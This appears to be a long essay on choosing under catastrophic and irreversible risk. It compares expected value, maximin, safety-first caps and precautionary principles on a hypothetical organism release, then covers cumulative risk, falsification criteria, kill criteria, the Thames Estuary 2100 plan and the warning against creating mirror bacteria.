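A government that maximises expected value releases the organism, because a release has an expected value of 4 units and never releasing is worth 0. A government that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It never releases the organism, because a release could lose 140 units, while never releasing is worth 0 for certain.

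Safety-first rules judge options by their probability of disaster. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, cites Roy's 1952 version, in which an investor picks the portfolio least likely to fall below a disaster threshold. In a milder version, the decision-maker caps that probability and picks the option with the highest expected value among those that stay under the cap. If the government counts any loss above 100 units as a catastrophe and sets the cap at 5 per cent, it can't release the organism.

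| | Release now | Never release |
|---|---|---|
| expected value | 4 | 0 |
| worst total | −140 | 0 |
| probability of catastrophe | 10% | 0% |

Each rule has a weakness. Maximin would lead to the same choice even if the organism had only a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Buchak's way of giving extra weight to bad outcomes is less extreme, because it still depends on their probability. A cap doesn't distinguish between losses beyond the threshold, so losing 140 units counts the same as losing 140 million.

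Expected value reflects both the size of a loss and its probability, but for extreme losses it depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, 600 trillion dollars. Few people could say whether an untried experiment has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, yet under Posner's estimate the expected cost is 600 million dollars in the first case and 600,000 dollars in the second.

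The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under standard economic assumptions, the expected loss from climate change can be infinite if the distribution of outcomes has a fat enough tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. On those assumptions, society should give up nearly all its income to avoid the loss. Analysts can prevent this result by limiting how bad they assume extinction is, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit. Phillips-Robins would still have officials begin with expected costs and benefits, but he would also require a plausible case in words whenever the result relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

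### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin is hard to defend as a rule for every decision. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug for heart disease that will probably save thousands of lives. Trials show that it is safe, but there is a 0.001 per cent chance that they missed a serious long-term problem that would harm millions. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special circumstances, and Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on his account. Gardiner recommends maximin when three conditions hold:

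- the person deciding has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- she cares little for what she might gain beyond what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes she could not accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option leads to either getting 100 dollars or being shot, and the other leads to either getting 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the probabilities, most people would give up the chance of an extra 50 dollars.

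With the original figures, the release example meets only the last of the three conditions. The advisers have given a probability, and the 20 units of benefit represent people who would escape a disease, so the government should care a great deal about them.

But suppose that the advisers withdraw their estimate and that handing out bed nets would bring 18 units without any danger. Releasing the organism would then gain at most 2 units more than the nets, and the case would meet Gardiner's conditions. A government that knew the probability of danger, *p*, and maximised expected value would also choose the nets unless *p* was below 0.0125, the point at which the expected value of release, 20 − 160*p*, equals 18.

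Maximin can be useful in such cases because the government can choose without settling on an exact value for *p*, though critics call it trivial because almost any sensible rule would give the same answer. The rule becomes controversial when the safe option is much worse. If the nets brought only 4 units, releasing would have the higher expected value at any *p* below 0.1, and a government that still chose the nets might be giving up a lot to avoid a small danger.

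Many economists object that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Gardiner's first condition is meant to answer this objection, since nobody can weigh a risk against a gain without a probability. Phillips-Robins replies that officials always have probabilities, at least implicitly. Officials can't avoid choosing, and Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they had assigned a probability to every event.

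This reply is weaker than it seems, because the government's choice doesn't reveal its estimate of *p*. If it refuses to release the organism, it may think that *p* is above 0.125, or it may think that *p* is 0.05 and be especially averse to catastrophe. Even if the choice did reveal an estimate, there might be no good evidence for it. Phillips-Robins makes a stronger point when he adds that officials can work through a question systematically and improve their estimates as they learn more.

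### What precautionary principles require

The precautionary principle has many versions. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* quotes one from the Bergen Declaration, which European ministers adopted in 1990. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against environmental degradation. But it gives no guidance on which measures to take or how much to spend.

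The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. One, for irreversible harm, is that people should pay extra to keep the option of preventing it while they learn more. This is close to the reasoning behind quasi-option value, and it gives a government little reason to pay extra if it expects to learn nothing.

His principle for catastrophic harm is that special measures can be justified against a catastrophe even when nobody can estimate its probability reliably. The right amount of protection depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what must be given up for protection. By never releasing the organism, the government gives up an average benefit of 18 units to avoid an average loss of 14. The extra 4 units are like the amount by which an insurance premium exceeds the expected loss, and householders often accept terms like that for fire insurance. If *p* were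 0.01, however, the government would be giving up 19.8 units to avoid an average loss of 1.4, which is much harder to justify.

### When every option could end in catastrophe

So far, holding the organism back has carried no risk. Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the insects will start a new epidemic, causing a loss of 140 units, and that releasing the organism would prevent it.

| | Release now | Never release |
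|---|---|---|
| expected value | 4 | −2.8 |
| worst total | −140 | −140 |
| probability of catastrophe | 10% | 2% |

Maximin no longer settles the choice, because the worst outcomes are equal. A common tie-breaker is to compare the second-worst outcomes, which are 20 for releasing the organism and 0 for holding back. The government would therefore release it, although releasing is five times as likely to end in catastrophe. Under maximin, the government would hold back if an epidemic caused a loss of 139 units and release the organism if it caused a loss of 141, but nobody could estimate the loss that exactly.

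A rule against anything that might cause a catastrophe does no better, since it forbids both options. Sunstein and others have raised this as a general objection to precaution. Phillips-Robins gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or might cause it. Every policy an official could choose leaves some chance of the worst pandemic.

Read replies that precaution means considering the dangers "in the round", including those of doing nothing. Someone who always stays at home to avoid traffic is not being cautious, because lack of exercise will harm her. This answers the crudest version of the objection. But the government can't judge its two dangers in the round without some idea of how likely each is. Read accepts that people can partly calculate some everyday risks, but thinks they must make most decisions by values, rules of thumb and evidence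 they can't put into numbers.

He also argues that uncertainty about the climate strengthens the case for cutting emissions, since disaster is harder to rule out when models are unreliable. He assumes that taking the risk offers a small gain and a possible loss with no clear limit, which is similar to Gardiner's conditions. When both options could lead to such a loss, uncertainty alone is not a reason to choose either one.

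Another reply is to ignore threats below some level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins objects that the right level differs from one danger to another, and that officials need numbers to set it. A 0.01 per cent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. Once officials have such numbers, he thinks, they may as well compare costs and benefits. Munthe's *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019) adds that such thresholds are arbitrary, and that ignoring an enormous danger because it is uncertain defeats the purpose of precaution. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) nevertheless suggests a simple plausibility check, so that money and attention don't go to fictional events.

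Daniel Steel's requirement of proportionality is a more promising reply. A precautionary rule must be consistent, meaning that it must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and efficient, meaning that it must achieve its level of protection at the lowest cost. In the epidemic example, a rule against any chance of catastrophe is inconsistent because it forbids both releasing and holding back, while a rule against any chance above 5 per cent is consistent because it forbids only the release. Efficiency then requires the government to refuse a licence rather than close the whole research institute, if refusal would prevent the release equally well.

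Munthe objects that efficiency doesn't determine how much protection to aim for. In the example, if the government lowered its limit to 1 per cent, it would again have no permitted option. He thinks any precautionary theory has to specify which sacrifices are worth making for protection, including the benefits people lose through delay.

The problem is worst for existential risks. The possible loss is so great that it seems to justify spending everything on investigating one danger, leaving nothing for the others. Munthe suggests that finding a "good enough" option could greatly increase how much is worth sacrificing to avoid anything riskier, which might also give people a reason to stop searching. He thinks a practical limit on applying the theory is slightly more promising.

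The government can sometimes follow Roy's rule without exact numbers. Having good reason to think that releasing is more likely to cause a catastrophe than holding back is enough, even if the government can't estimate either probability.

Even a rule based only on such comparisons conflicts with other principles of rational choice, as Martin Peterson proved in 2006. In one version of the rule, a person must reject the act more likely to cause a catastrophe, and if two acts are equally likely to cause one, she may choose either. Suppose two projects each have a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 5 units and a 39 per cent chance of gaining 10, while the second has a 39 per cent chance of gaining 5 and a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10. The second is plainly better, but the rule allows her to choose the first.

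Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's proof assumes people can always compare outcomes and probabilities, which is often untrue in the cases that call for precaution. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers him by proving the conflict without that assumption. Stewart allows that a defender of precaution might give up the part about equally dangerous acts and choose between such acts by their other benefits, which would favor the second project. But then no benefit could justify even the smallest increase in the probability of catastrophe. A cap avoids that result by allowing trade-offs below the limit, though it requires at least a rough estimate of the probability.

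### Small risks that add up

A cap on the risk of each decision can still allow a large risk overall. If an activity has a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A society that wants to keep its risk of ruin over a century to 1 per cent must keep the yearly risk to about 0.01 per cent and divide that allowance among all the activities that could ruin it.

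The risk adds up in this way only if the danger returns each year. Suppose a new dam has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that will make it collapse when the reservoir first fills, and is otherwise sound. Once the reservoir is full, the danger has passed, so the risk over a century is still 1 per cent. Releasing a single organism is similar, because the organism either is dangerous or isn't. But if the government released a different organism every year, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten was dangerous. A government that considered only the expected value of each release would approve all ten.

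The yearly risk may also fall. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its current level every year, the total risk never exceeds about 18 per cent, however long the activity continues. If the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent, ruin is almost certain eventually. An estimate of the risk over a century therefore depends as much on whether people will make the activity safer as on how dangerous it is today.

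The case for a firm limit is strongest when the danger returns every year, nobody has a credible way of reducing it, and stopping would not create a comparable danger. An example would be a laboratory that stores a lethal virus for no important purpose. The case is weaker when people can reduce the risk and stopping at once would be very harmful. For example, a country might run dangerous power stations for ten more years while it builds replacements. With a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, it would accept a total risk of 9.6 per cent, which could be justified only if an immediate shutdown would be even worse.

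A yearly limit can even increase the total risk. Suppose a country has a 0.5 per cent chance of ruin from floods each year. An engineering project would end that danger, but has a 2 per cent chance of ruining the country in the first year. The country's risk over the century is about 39 per cent if it does nothing and 2 per cent if it goes ahead, but a yearly limit of 1 per cent would forbid the project.

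Kirk's way of ranking plans leads to the same mistake. He compares the chances of surviving the first period, and looks at later periods only if those chances are equal. The country has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the first year if it does nothing and a 98 per cent chance with the project, so he would have to rank doing nothing higher.

Putting survival first does not follow from Kirk's three conditions on any well-formed way of evaluating plans, though Kirk claims it does, because a much worse ranking also meets all three. A country could rank plans only by how well things would go if it survived, and ignore how likely survival was, as long as there was some chance of it. The better reason to put great weight on survival is that ruin destroys so much of what people value.

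### Is a ban easier to undo than a release?

A government can lift a ban on releasing an organism, but it can't recall the organism once it is released. This may seem an obvious reason to ban the release whenever there is doubt, and Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to change supports the same conclusion.

The argument works only if someone would lift the ban after learning that the organism is harmless, because a ban that nobody would ever lift is no better than deciding never to release. Suppose the perfect greenhouse test is available after all, and ignore the epidemic. Waiting is then better than releasing now only if the probability that the government lifts its ban after a good result is above four ninths, the same threshold as for a test that may not finish in time.

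People may also lose the knowledge they need to resume the work once a ban ends. During a twenty-year ban, the scientists who bred the organism might retire, their laboratory might close and the breeding stock might die. Parliament could repeal the ban in an afternoon, but new scientists might need ten years to produce the organism again. The government could avoid this by paying a small team to maintain the stock and its records, and it should count their wages as part of the cost of a reversible ban.

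Rivals may go ahead in the meantime. Suppose that a less careful neighbour is developing its own version of the organism, which has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. On the same scale of gains and losses, that release would be worth 20 − 160 × 0.3 = −28 to the government. If the government waits for the test, the neighbour goes ahead with probability *s*, and waiting is worth

9 × (1 − *s*) − 28*s* = 9 − 37*s*.

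If releasing its own organism now would keep the neighbour's version out, the government should release it when *s* is above about 0.14. If it would not, releasing it would only add the government's own risk to the neighbour's. A minister who says that "someone else will do it anyway" should therefore explain how going first would keep the other version out.

Cremer and Kemp think writers on existential risk dismiss bans too readily. They mention the 1976 convention against hostile modification of the environment. The United States had tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and the convention seems to have curtailed further such research. This shows that rivals can sometimes agree to restrain themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so with a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage.

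A ban may be hard to lift because of the powers that governments acquire to enforce it. Cremer and Kemp call it the "Stomp Reflex" when governments use emergency powers to reassert their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they write that its provisions broadly underpin the country's current surveillance network. The danger of nuclear war also served to justify letting the president alone order a nuclear attack.

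They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for each disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more of these powers when a response is already going badly.

How far this counts against a ban depends on what the government needs to enforce it. The government can refuse one laboratory a licence under ordinary law. But if anyone could make the organism at home, a complete ban might require constant surveillance of everybody, a possibility Bostrom has discussed. The surveillance might then be much harder to end than the ban.

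The argument also changes once an activity is under way. Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp point out that if a war or another disaster stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would quickly follow. A sudden ban after decades of spraying could also cause rapid warming, and lifting the ban later would not undo the damage.

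### Choosing the option that people can correct

All these calculations require some estimate of what would happen. If nobody can compare the long-run consequences of two acts, as DiGiovanni argues, a person might instead choose the one that better preserves the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* considers a permissive rule for choosing with a set of probabilities, under which a person may choose either of two acts if neither is better according to every probability in the set. This can happen when the acts' indirect effects are important but obscure. She could then choose the act that is easier to correct, without claiming that its total consequences are better.

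If she does claim that, she needs to judge the consequences. DiGiovanni argues in *Cluelessness* (2026) that a rule of thumb doesn't justify an act on impartial grounds unless there is reason to think the rule tracks the act's expected consequences. He allows that someone who accepts most of his argument might still defend a cautious strategy, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, but they would have to show that it doesn't depend on arbitrary guesses about possibilities nobody has thought of.

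For example, a foundation could spend its money now on a medical programme whose long-run effects it can't judge, or keep the money for twenty years and decide then. Keeping the money seems easier to correct. But later trustees may be foolish or dishonest, and people the programme would have cured will die in the meantime. If the foundation prefers to keep the money because of the consequences, it has to judge that the benefit of deciding later outweighs that risk and those deaths. This is easier than judging the whole future, since it concerns one fund over twenty years. DiGiovanni could reply that the effects after those twenty years are just as hard to judge whichever option the foundation chooses.

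The forum post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* makes the related point that it seems strange if trying to become less clueless is no better justified than acting at random. But the post also notes that gaining knowledge takes resources, and that new information can make an imprecise probability vaguer.

Being able to correct a mistake is also of little use to someone who can't recognise one. If nobody will ever be able to compare total consequences, the later trustees won't know what to correct. If further inquiry can still help, as Chappell argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, the trustees may know more than the foundation does today, and keeping the money could be valuable. But then the foundation can make at least a rough estimate of what waiting is worth, so it doesn't have to use correctability as a substitute for comparing consequences.

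A strict version of the proposal cannot settle the original release example without such estimates. Under this version, a person would prefer one option to another only if it left open every result that the other did, and some further ones. The possible totals after a release are 20 and −140, and after waiting they are 10, 0 and −150. Waiting leaves the government more choices but rules out a total of 20. To prefer waiting, the government has to judge that the lost benefit matters less than the choices it keeps.

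Someone may instead value correctability for its own sake, perhaps because she thinks the present generation owes later ones a choice. DiGiovanni accepts that other kinds of moral norms can guide people who are clueless about total consequences. A person with this view wouldn't need to show that the world will go better overall, but she would still have to predict which option will leave people able to change course, and decide whose ability to do so matters most. If the government releases the organism, later generations can't choose to live without it, but if the government waits, some people will die of the disease before anyone can reconsider.

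## Writing the conditions for giving up a view or a plan

Keeping a choice open does little good if people don't know what would make them change their decision. The minister who holds the organism back needs to know which result would justify releasing it. Philosophers of science have long argued about the same problem for theories, where the mistake to correct is a false belief.

In 1919, Karl Popper grew suspicious of theories that seemed to explain everything. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper realised that Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying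 to save one, and so could Freud's. If a theory fits everything people could do, its fit with what they actually do is no evidence for it.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun would bend passing starlight, and astronomers could check this by photographing stars during an eclipse. If they had found no shift in the stars' positions, the theory would have failed. Popper admits in a footnote that about half of the effect also follows from older physics if light consists of particles. The astronomers therefore had to measure the size of the shift as well as detect it.

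Popper concluded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". People must agree, before they look, which observations would count against a theory, because they can always reinterpret a result afterwards. Popper thought Marx's followers had done this when some of their early predictions failed, changing both the theory and their reading of the evidence until the two agreed. He also asked whether psychoanalysts had ever agreed on what a patient could do that would refute psychoanalysis itself, and not just one diagnosis.

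### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out a difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Scientists never test a theory alone. To derive a prediction *O* from a theory *T*, they also need other assumptions, A₁, A₂ and so on, about their instruments and the circumstances. If *O* turns out to be false, it follows only that

*T*, A₁, A₂, … are not all true.

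When a prediction fails, scientists can't determine by logic alone which of the assumptions behind it to give up. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point to all beliefs, arguing that a person can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if she changes enough of her other beliefs. Philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice had to decide whether a failed prediction was the fault of Newton's theory or of another assumption. When Uranus did not move as the theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that all the planets were known, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He responded the same way when Mercury was slightly off course, proposing another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein showed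 that his own theory accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

Popper knew such rescues were always possible. He thought an assumption added only to save a theory lowered its scientific status. But this is advice about how scientists should behave, and they still have to judge when an assumption has been added only for that purpose. Le Verrier's first rescue was respectable because other astronomers could look for the planet.

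### Lakatos and Feyerabend on when to give up

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to keep what was right in Popper's view while accepting Duhem's point. According to Lakatos, Popper held that scientists should conjecture boldly and refute severely, and that virtue lies in eliminating errors ruthlessly rather than avoiding them cautiously.

Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme over time instead of a single theory by a single test. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some come true, as with the discovery of Neptune. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain failures after the event. On this account, scientists may ignore a failed prediction for a while,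 but a long series of such explanations counts against the programme.

Paul Feyerabend asked how long Lakatos would let scientists wait for a degenerating programme to recover. If they may wait at all, he argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), they may as well wait a little longer. Lakatos's standard therefore never requires them to give up a programme unless it includes a time limit, and a time limit may lead them to drop a programme just before it recovers.

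An idea that seems refuted can recover much later. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him. About a century later, physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. A chemist with a strict condition for abandoning the idea would have dropped it in the 1830s and missed something important.

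Lakatos accepted that it never became irrational to continue with a failing research programme. He asked only that its supporters admit its poor record, and added that journals might refuse their papers and foundations might refuse them money. This is a reasonable answer for science, where some people can keep working on an unpopular idea while others try something else. But it shifts the question of when to stop from what scientists should believe to what foundations should fund, and foundations have to decide by the end of the financial year.

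### Why a condition for an act can be sharper

A person can often say what would make her give up a plan even if she can't say what would make her give up a belief. Suppose the operator of a ski lift hears a grinding noise that could come from the cable, the motor or a loose panel. He doesn't have to solve Duhem's problem and work out which one is at fault before he stops the lift, because the noise makes an accident likely enough to justify stopping whichever it is.

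The stakes of an act also determine the probability of harm at which holding back becomes better than going ahead. Beliefs lack such a dividing line, so a physicist's confidence in a theory may drift down from 90 to 70 per cent without passing any point at which she has obviously given it up.

Duhem's problem can return when people dispute the result of a test. If a greenhouse trial produces an alarming result, the company that bred the organism may blame a contaminated cage, and it may be right. Scientists could argue about that for years, but a government can decide beforehand what to do in the meantime, for example by announcing that a disputed trial does not count as a pass. That rule gives anyone who opposes the release a reason to dispute every trial, so it should also specify who may declare a trial void and by what date.

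### The threshold in the release example

Suppose the government has held the organism back for the first period. If *p* is now the probability that the organism is dangerous, releasing it in the second period is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 150*p* = 10 − 160*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 10/160, or 6.25 per cent. This is half the limit of 12.5 per cent for a release at the start, because a late release brings only one period of benefit for the same possible loss.

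The advisers began with a 10 per cent chance that the organism was dangerous, so the odds that it was harmless were 9 to 1. At 6.25 per cent, the odds are 15 to 1. To move the odds that far, the evidence must be at least 15/9, or about 1.67, times as likely if the organism is harmless as if it is dangerous. For a government that goes by averages, a result justifies release if it reaches this ratio and not otherwise, so the ratio can be written directly into the condition for release.

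Take a greenhouse test with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Result | Harmless | Dangerous | Chance of danger given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50% |
| no alarm | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.2% |

Silence is nine times as likely from a harmless organism as from a dangerous one, so it easily passes the threshold. If the government waits for the test and obeys it, it can expect

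0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 150 = 6.6,

which is better than the 4 it would get by releasing the organism at once.

False alarms reduce this value. With the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of *f*, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *f*) − 1.5 = 7.5 − 9*f*. If *f* is above about 39 per cent, this is less than 4, and the government would do better not to wait for the test because it would cancel too many harmless releases.

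However, a test that was not worth waiting for may still be worth obeying once a government has waited. Suppose the government learns in the second period that the false-alarm rate is 50 per cent. Obeying the test is worth 3, which is less than the 4 from releasing in the first period, but that option has gone. The alternatives are now to release regardless of the result, worth −6, or never to release, worth 0, so the government should obey the test.

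The people who design a test can often choose how easily it raises an alarm. The next table gives three possible settings for one test. A stricter setting catches more dangerous organisms but also stops more harmless ones.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value of waiting | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 0.99 | 0.30 | 6.15 | 0.1% |
| middle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 1% |
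| lenient | 0.70 | 0.02 | 4.32 | 3% |

The middle setting has the best average. The strict setting averages 0.45 units less but makes a catastrophe ten times less likely, so a government that gives catastrophe extra weight would probably choose it. The choice therefore depends as much on values as on science, and a government that leaves it to the laboratory lets the laboratory make that value judgment.

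Since half of all alarms at the middle setting come from harmless organisms, the company will reasonably want a second test after an alarm. But one alarm followed by one clear result only brings the probability of danger back to 10 per cent, which is still above the threshold. Two clear results out of three would bring it down to 1.2 per cent. Even this assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is probably false if all three tests are run in the same badly designed greenhouse.

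### How much clean experience is enough?

Many conditions for going ahead require a period without accidents. Suppose that a laboratory's containment system has the same independent chance *q* of leaking on every run. The probability of *n* runs without a leak is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is greater than about 3/*n*, this probability is below 5 per cent, so after *n* clean runs the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is at most about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3 per cent after a hundred clean runs and 0.3 per cent after a thousand.

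This confidence means that if the leak rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

The rule shows how demanding some innocent-sounding conditions are. A regulator who wants the same confidence that the leak rate is below one in ten thousand has to ask for 30,000 clean runs. At one run a day, that takes 82 years, so she has in effect banned the work. She may have good reasons for a ban, but she should know that she is imposing one. If one leak occurs during the runs, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. That is a minor setback if a leak only wets the floor, but a single leak of a lethal virus may be the disaster itself.

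Repeated trials of a single organism need a different calculation, based on how likely each trial would be to reveal the danger if it existed. If harmless organisms never cause an alarm, a series of trials without an alarm lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to below 6.25 per cent only when a dangerous organism would have had less than a 60 per cent chance of getting through every trial unnoticed.

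| Chance that one trial reveals a danger | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 511 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

The bottom row describes the first period after a full release, which goes equally well whether or not the organism is dangerous. It would also describe a greenhouse trial of an organism that is dangerous only to a fish that isn't in the greenhouse. If none of the trials could have gone wrong, requiring five hundred clean trials is no stricter than requiring five.

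### Kill criteria

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who studies decision-making, calls such conditions kill criteria. In an interview on Lux Capital's podcast, she explains that people who begin something expect to stop if things go badly, but then usually carry on. Someone who bought a share at 50 and sees it at 40 can hope to get her money back until she sells. Duke therefore advises people to imagine, before they begin, that the project has failed, and to write down the early signs they would have noticed. She had salespeople imagine that it was six months later and they had lost a deal.

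Her main illustration is an expedition to Mount Everest in the 1990s. By her account, its leader, Rob Hall, had set a turnaround time of 1 p.m. Anyone not at the summit by then had to go back, however close they were, because a later descent would leave them on dangerous ground in the dark. The route was crowded that day, and at about 11.30 Hall told three of the climbers that the summit was still three hours away. They realized they would arrive far too late, so they turned back and survived. Hall reached the summit at 2 p.m. and waited there for a client, Doug Hansen. Hansen arrived at 4 p.m., and both men died.

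The climbers turned back while they still had plenty of oxygen and nothing had gone wrong. When the harm is irreversible, a good condition should prompt people to retreat this early, because it may be too late once the danger is obvious. The 1 p.m. limit came from counting back from nightfall the hours needed to descend, not from any danger at that hour.

Jon Krakauer, a journalist on the same expedition, remembered the rule as less definite. He wrote in *Into Thin Air* (1997) that Hall had mentioned both one and two o'clock but never told the climbers which applied. If so, the condition was weak even before anyone broke it. Either way, Hall's case shows that writing a condition down does not ensure that people will follow it.

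In her book *Quit* (2022), Duke recommends that a kill criterion combine an observable state with a date for checking it. A company might resolve to end a project unless it has fifty paying customers by 30 June. Without the date, Feyerabend's objection would apply, because the managers could always say that the customers were still coming. If they set only a date, they would reconsider the project that day with no agreed test for ending it.

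The psychologist Barry Staw studied decisions such as whether to keep investing in a failing project. Duke cites his research as evidence that people who set benchmarks in advance decide almost as well as someone new to the problem. It is less clear whether benchmarks help as much when careers, elections or lives depend on the decision, and Duke thinks leaders find it especially hard to abandon a war.

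### Signposts, triggers and the Thames

A single date suits a project that either works or doesn't. For slow problems with several possible responses, planners have developed adaptive pathways. They draw up a series of measures, such as repairing a sea wall, raising it and replacing it, and decide which to take next as they learn more. A signpost is a quantity they monitor to see whether the current measure will remain adequate. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which they start the next measure.

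The trigger has to come well before the current measure fails. Suppose a flood barrier will protect a city until the sea has risen 80 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 24 centimetres in that time, so the city must start on the replacement when the rise reaches 56 centimetres. If the sea rises 12 millimetres a year, the city must start at 44 centimetres. A trigger based only on the present level can't be right for both rates, so planners also have to track how fast the sea is rising.

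The best-known example of this approach is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. The present Thames Barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the 1953 flood that led to it. A government that waited for another such flood before ordering a replacement could leave the city exposed for decades.

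Nobody knew in 2012 how far the sea would rise by 2100, so the agency chose to maintain and improve the existing defences for the first few decades while keeping later options open. Building for the worst case at once would have been enormously expensive, and building for the most likely case would have relied on the sea rising no further than expected. The later options included improving the barrier, building a new one further downstream and, if the sea rose very quickly, building a permanent barrage with locks for ships. Local authorities also had to keep land beside the river free for higher walls, since a wall cannot be raised once somebody builds flats against it.

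The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, how much people have built on the flood plain and how much tidal habitat remains. It does a lighter review every five years and a full one every ten.

After the first full review, the agency updated the plan in 2023 to require higher walls upstream of the barrier by 2050, fifteen years earlier than originally planned. The agency also expects to choose the barrier's long-term replacement by about 2040, so that it can be ready by 2070. In this respect the plan has worked as a revisable commitment, because the agency used new measurements to change the timetable without starting again. Paying for a new barrier will be harder, since it costs far more than moving a date.

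One indicator, the number of times the barrier closes each year, shows why triggers need interpretation. The barrier's engineers prefer not to close it more than about 50 times a year, because frequent use leaves less time for maintenance and makes a failure more likely. In the very wet winter of 2013–14 they closed it 50 times, mostly because of high river flows. If the rule had been to build a new barrier after any year with 50 closures, one exceptional winter would have committed the country to spending billions. A ten-year average would avoid that false alarm but take longer to reveal a real change, so here too planners have to weigh the false-alarm rate against the detection rate.

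The method works on the Thames because the sea rises slowly, people have measured its level for a long time, and each step leaves time for the next. It would do little for the government in the release example, because it would get no early warning.

### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a real case with few warnings and a possibly irreversible catastrophe. Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some of its parts.

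In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems would probably fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would not affect them (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Such bacteria might then spread through many ecosystems and kill large numbers of people, animals and plants. Some members of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

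The group thinks that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They recommend that research with that aim not be permitted or funded. They estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

This has the form of a revisable commitment, with a default and a condition for giving it up, but the condition is very loose. Adamala and colleagues do not describe an experiment that would satisfy it, state how strong the evidence must be or say who would judge it. They invite arguments and evidence that they have not considered, which is a good scientific attitude, but Adler could have made the same invitation.

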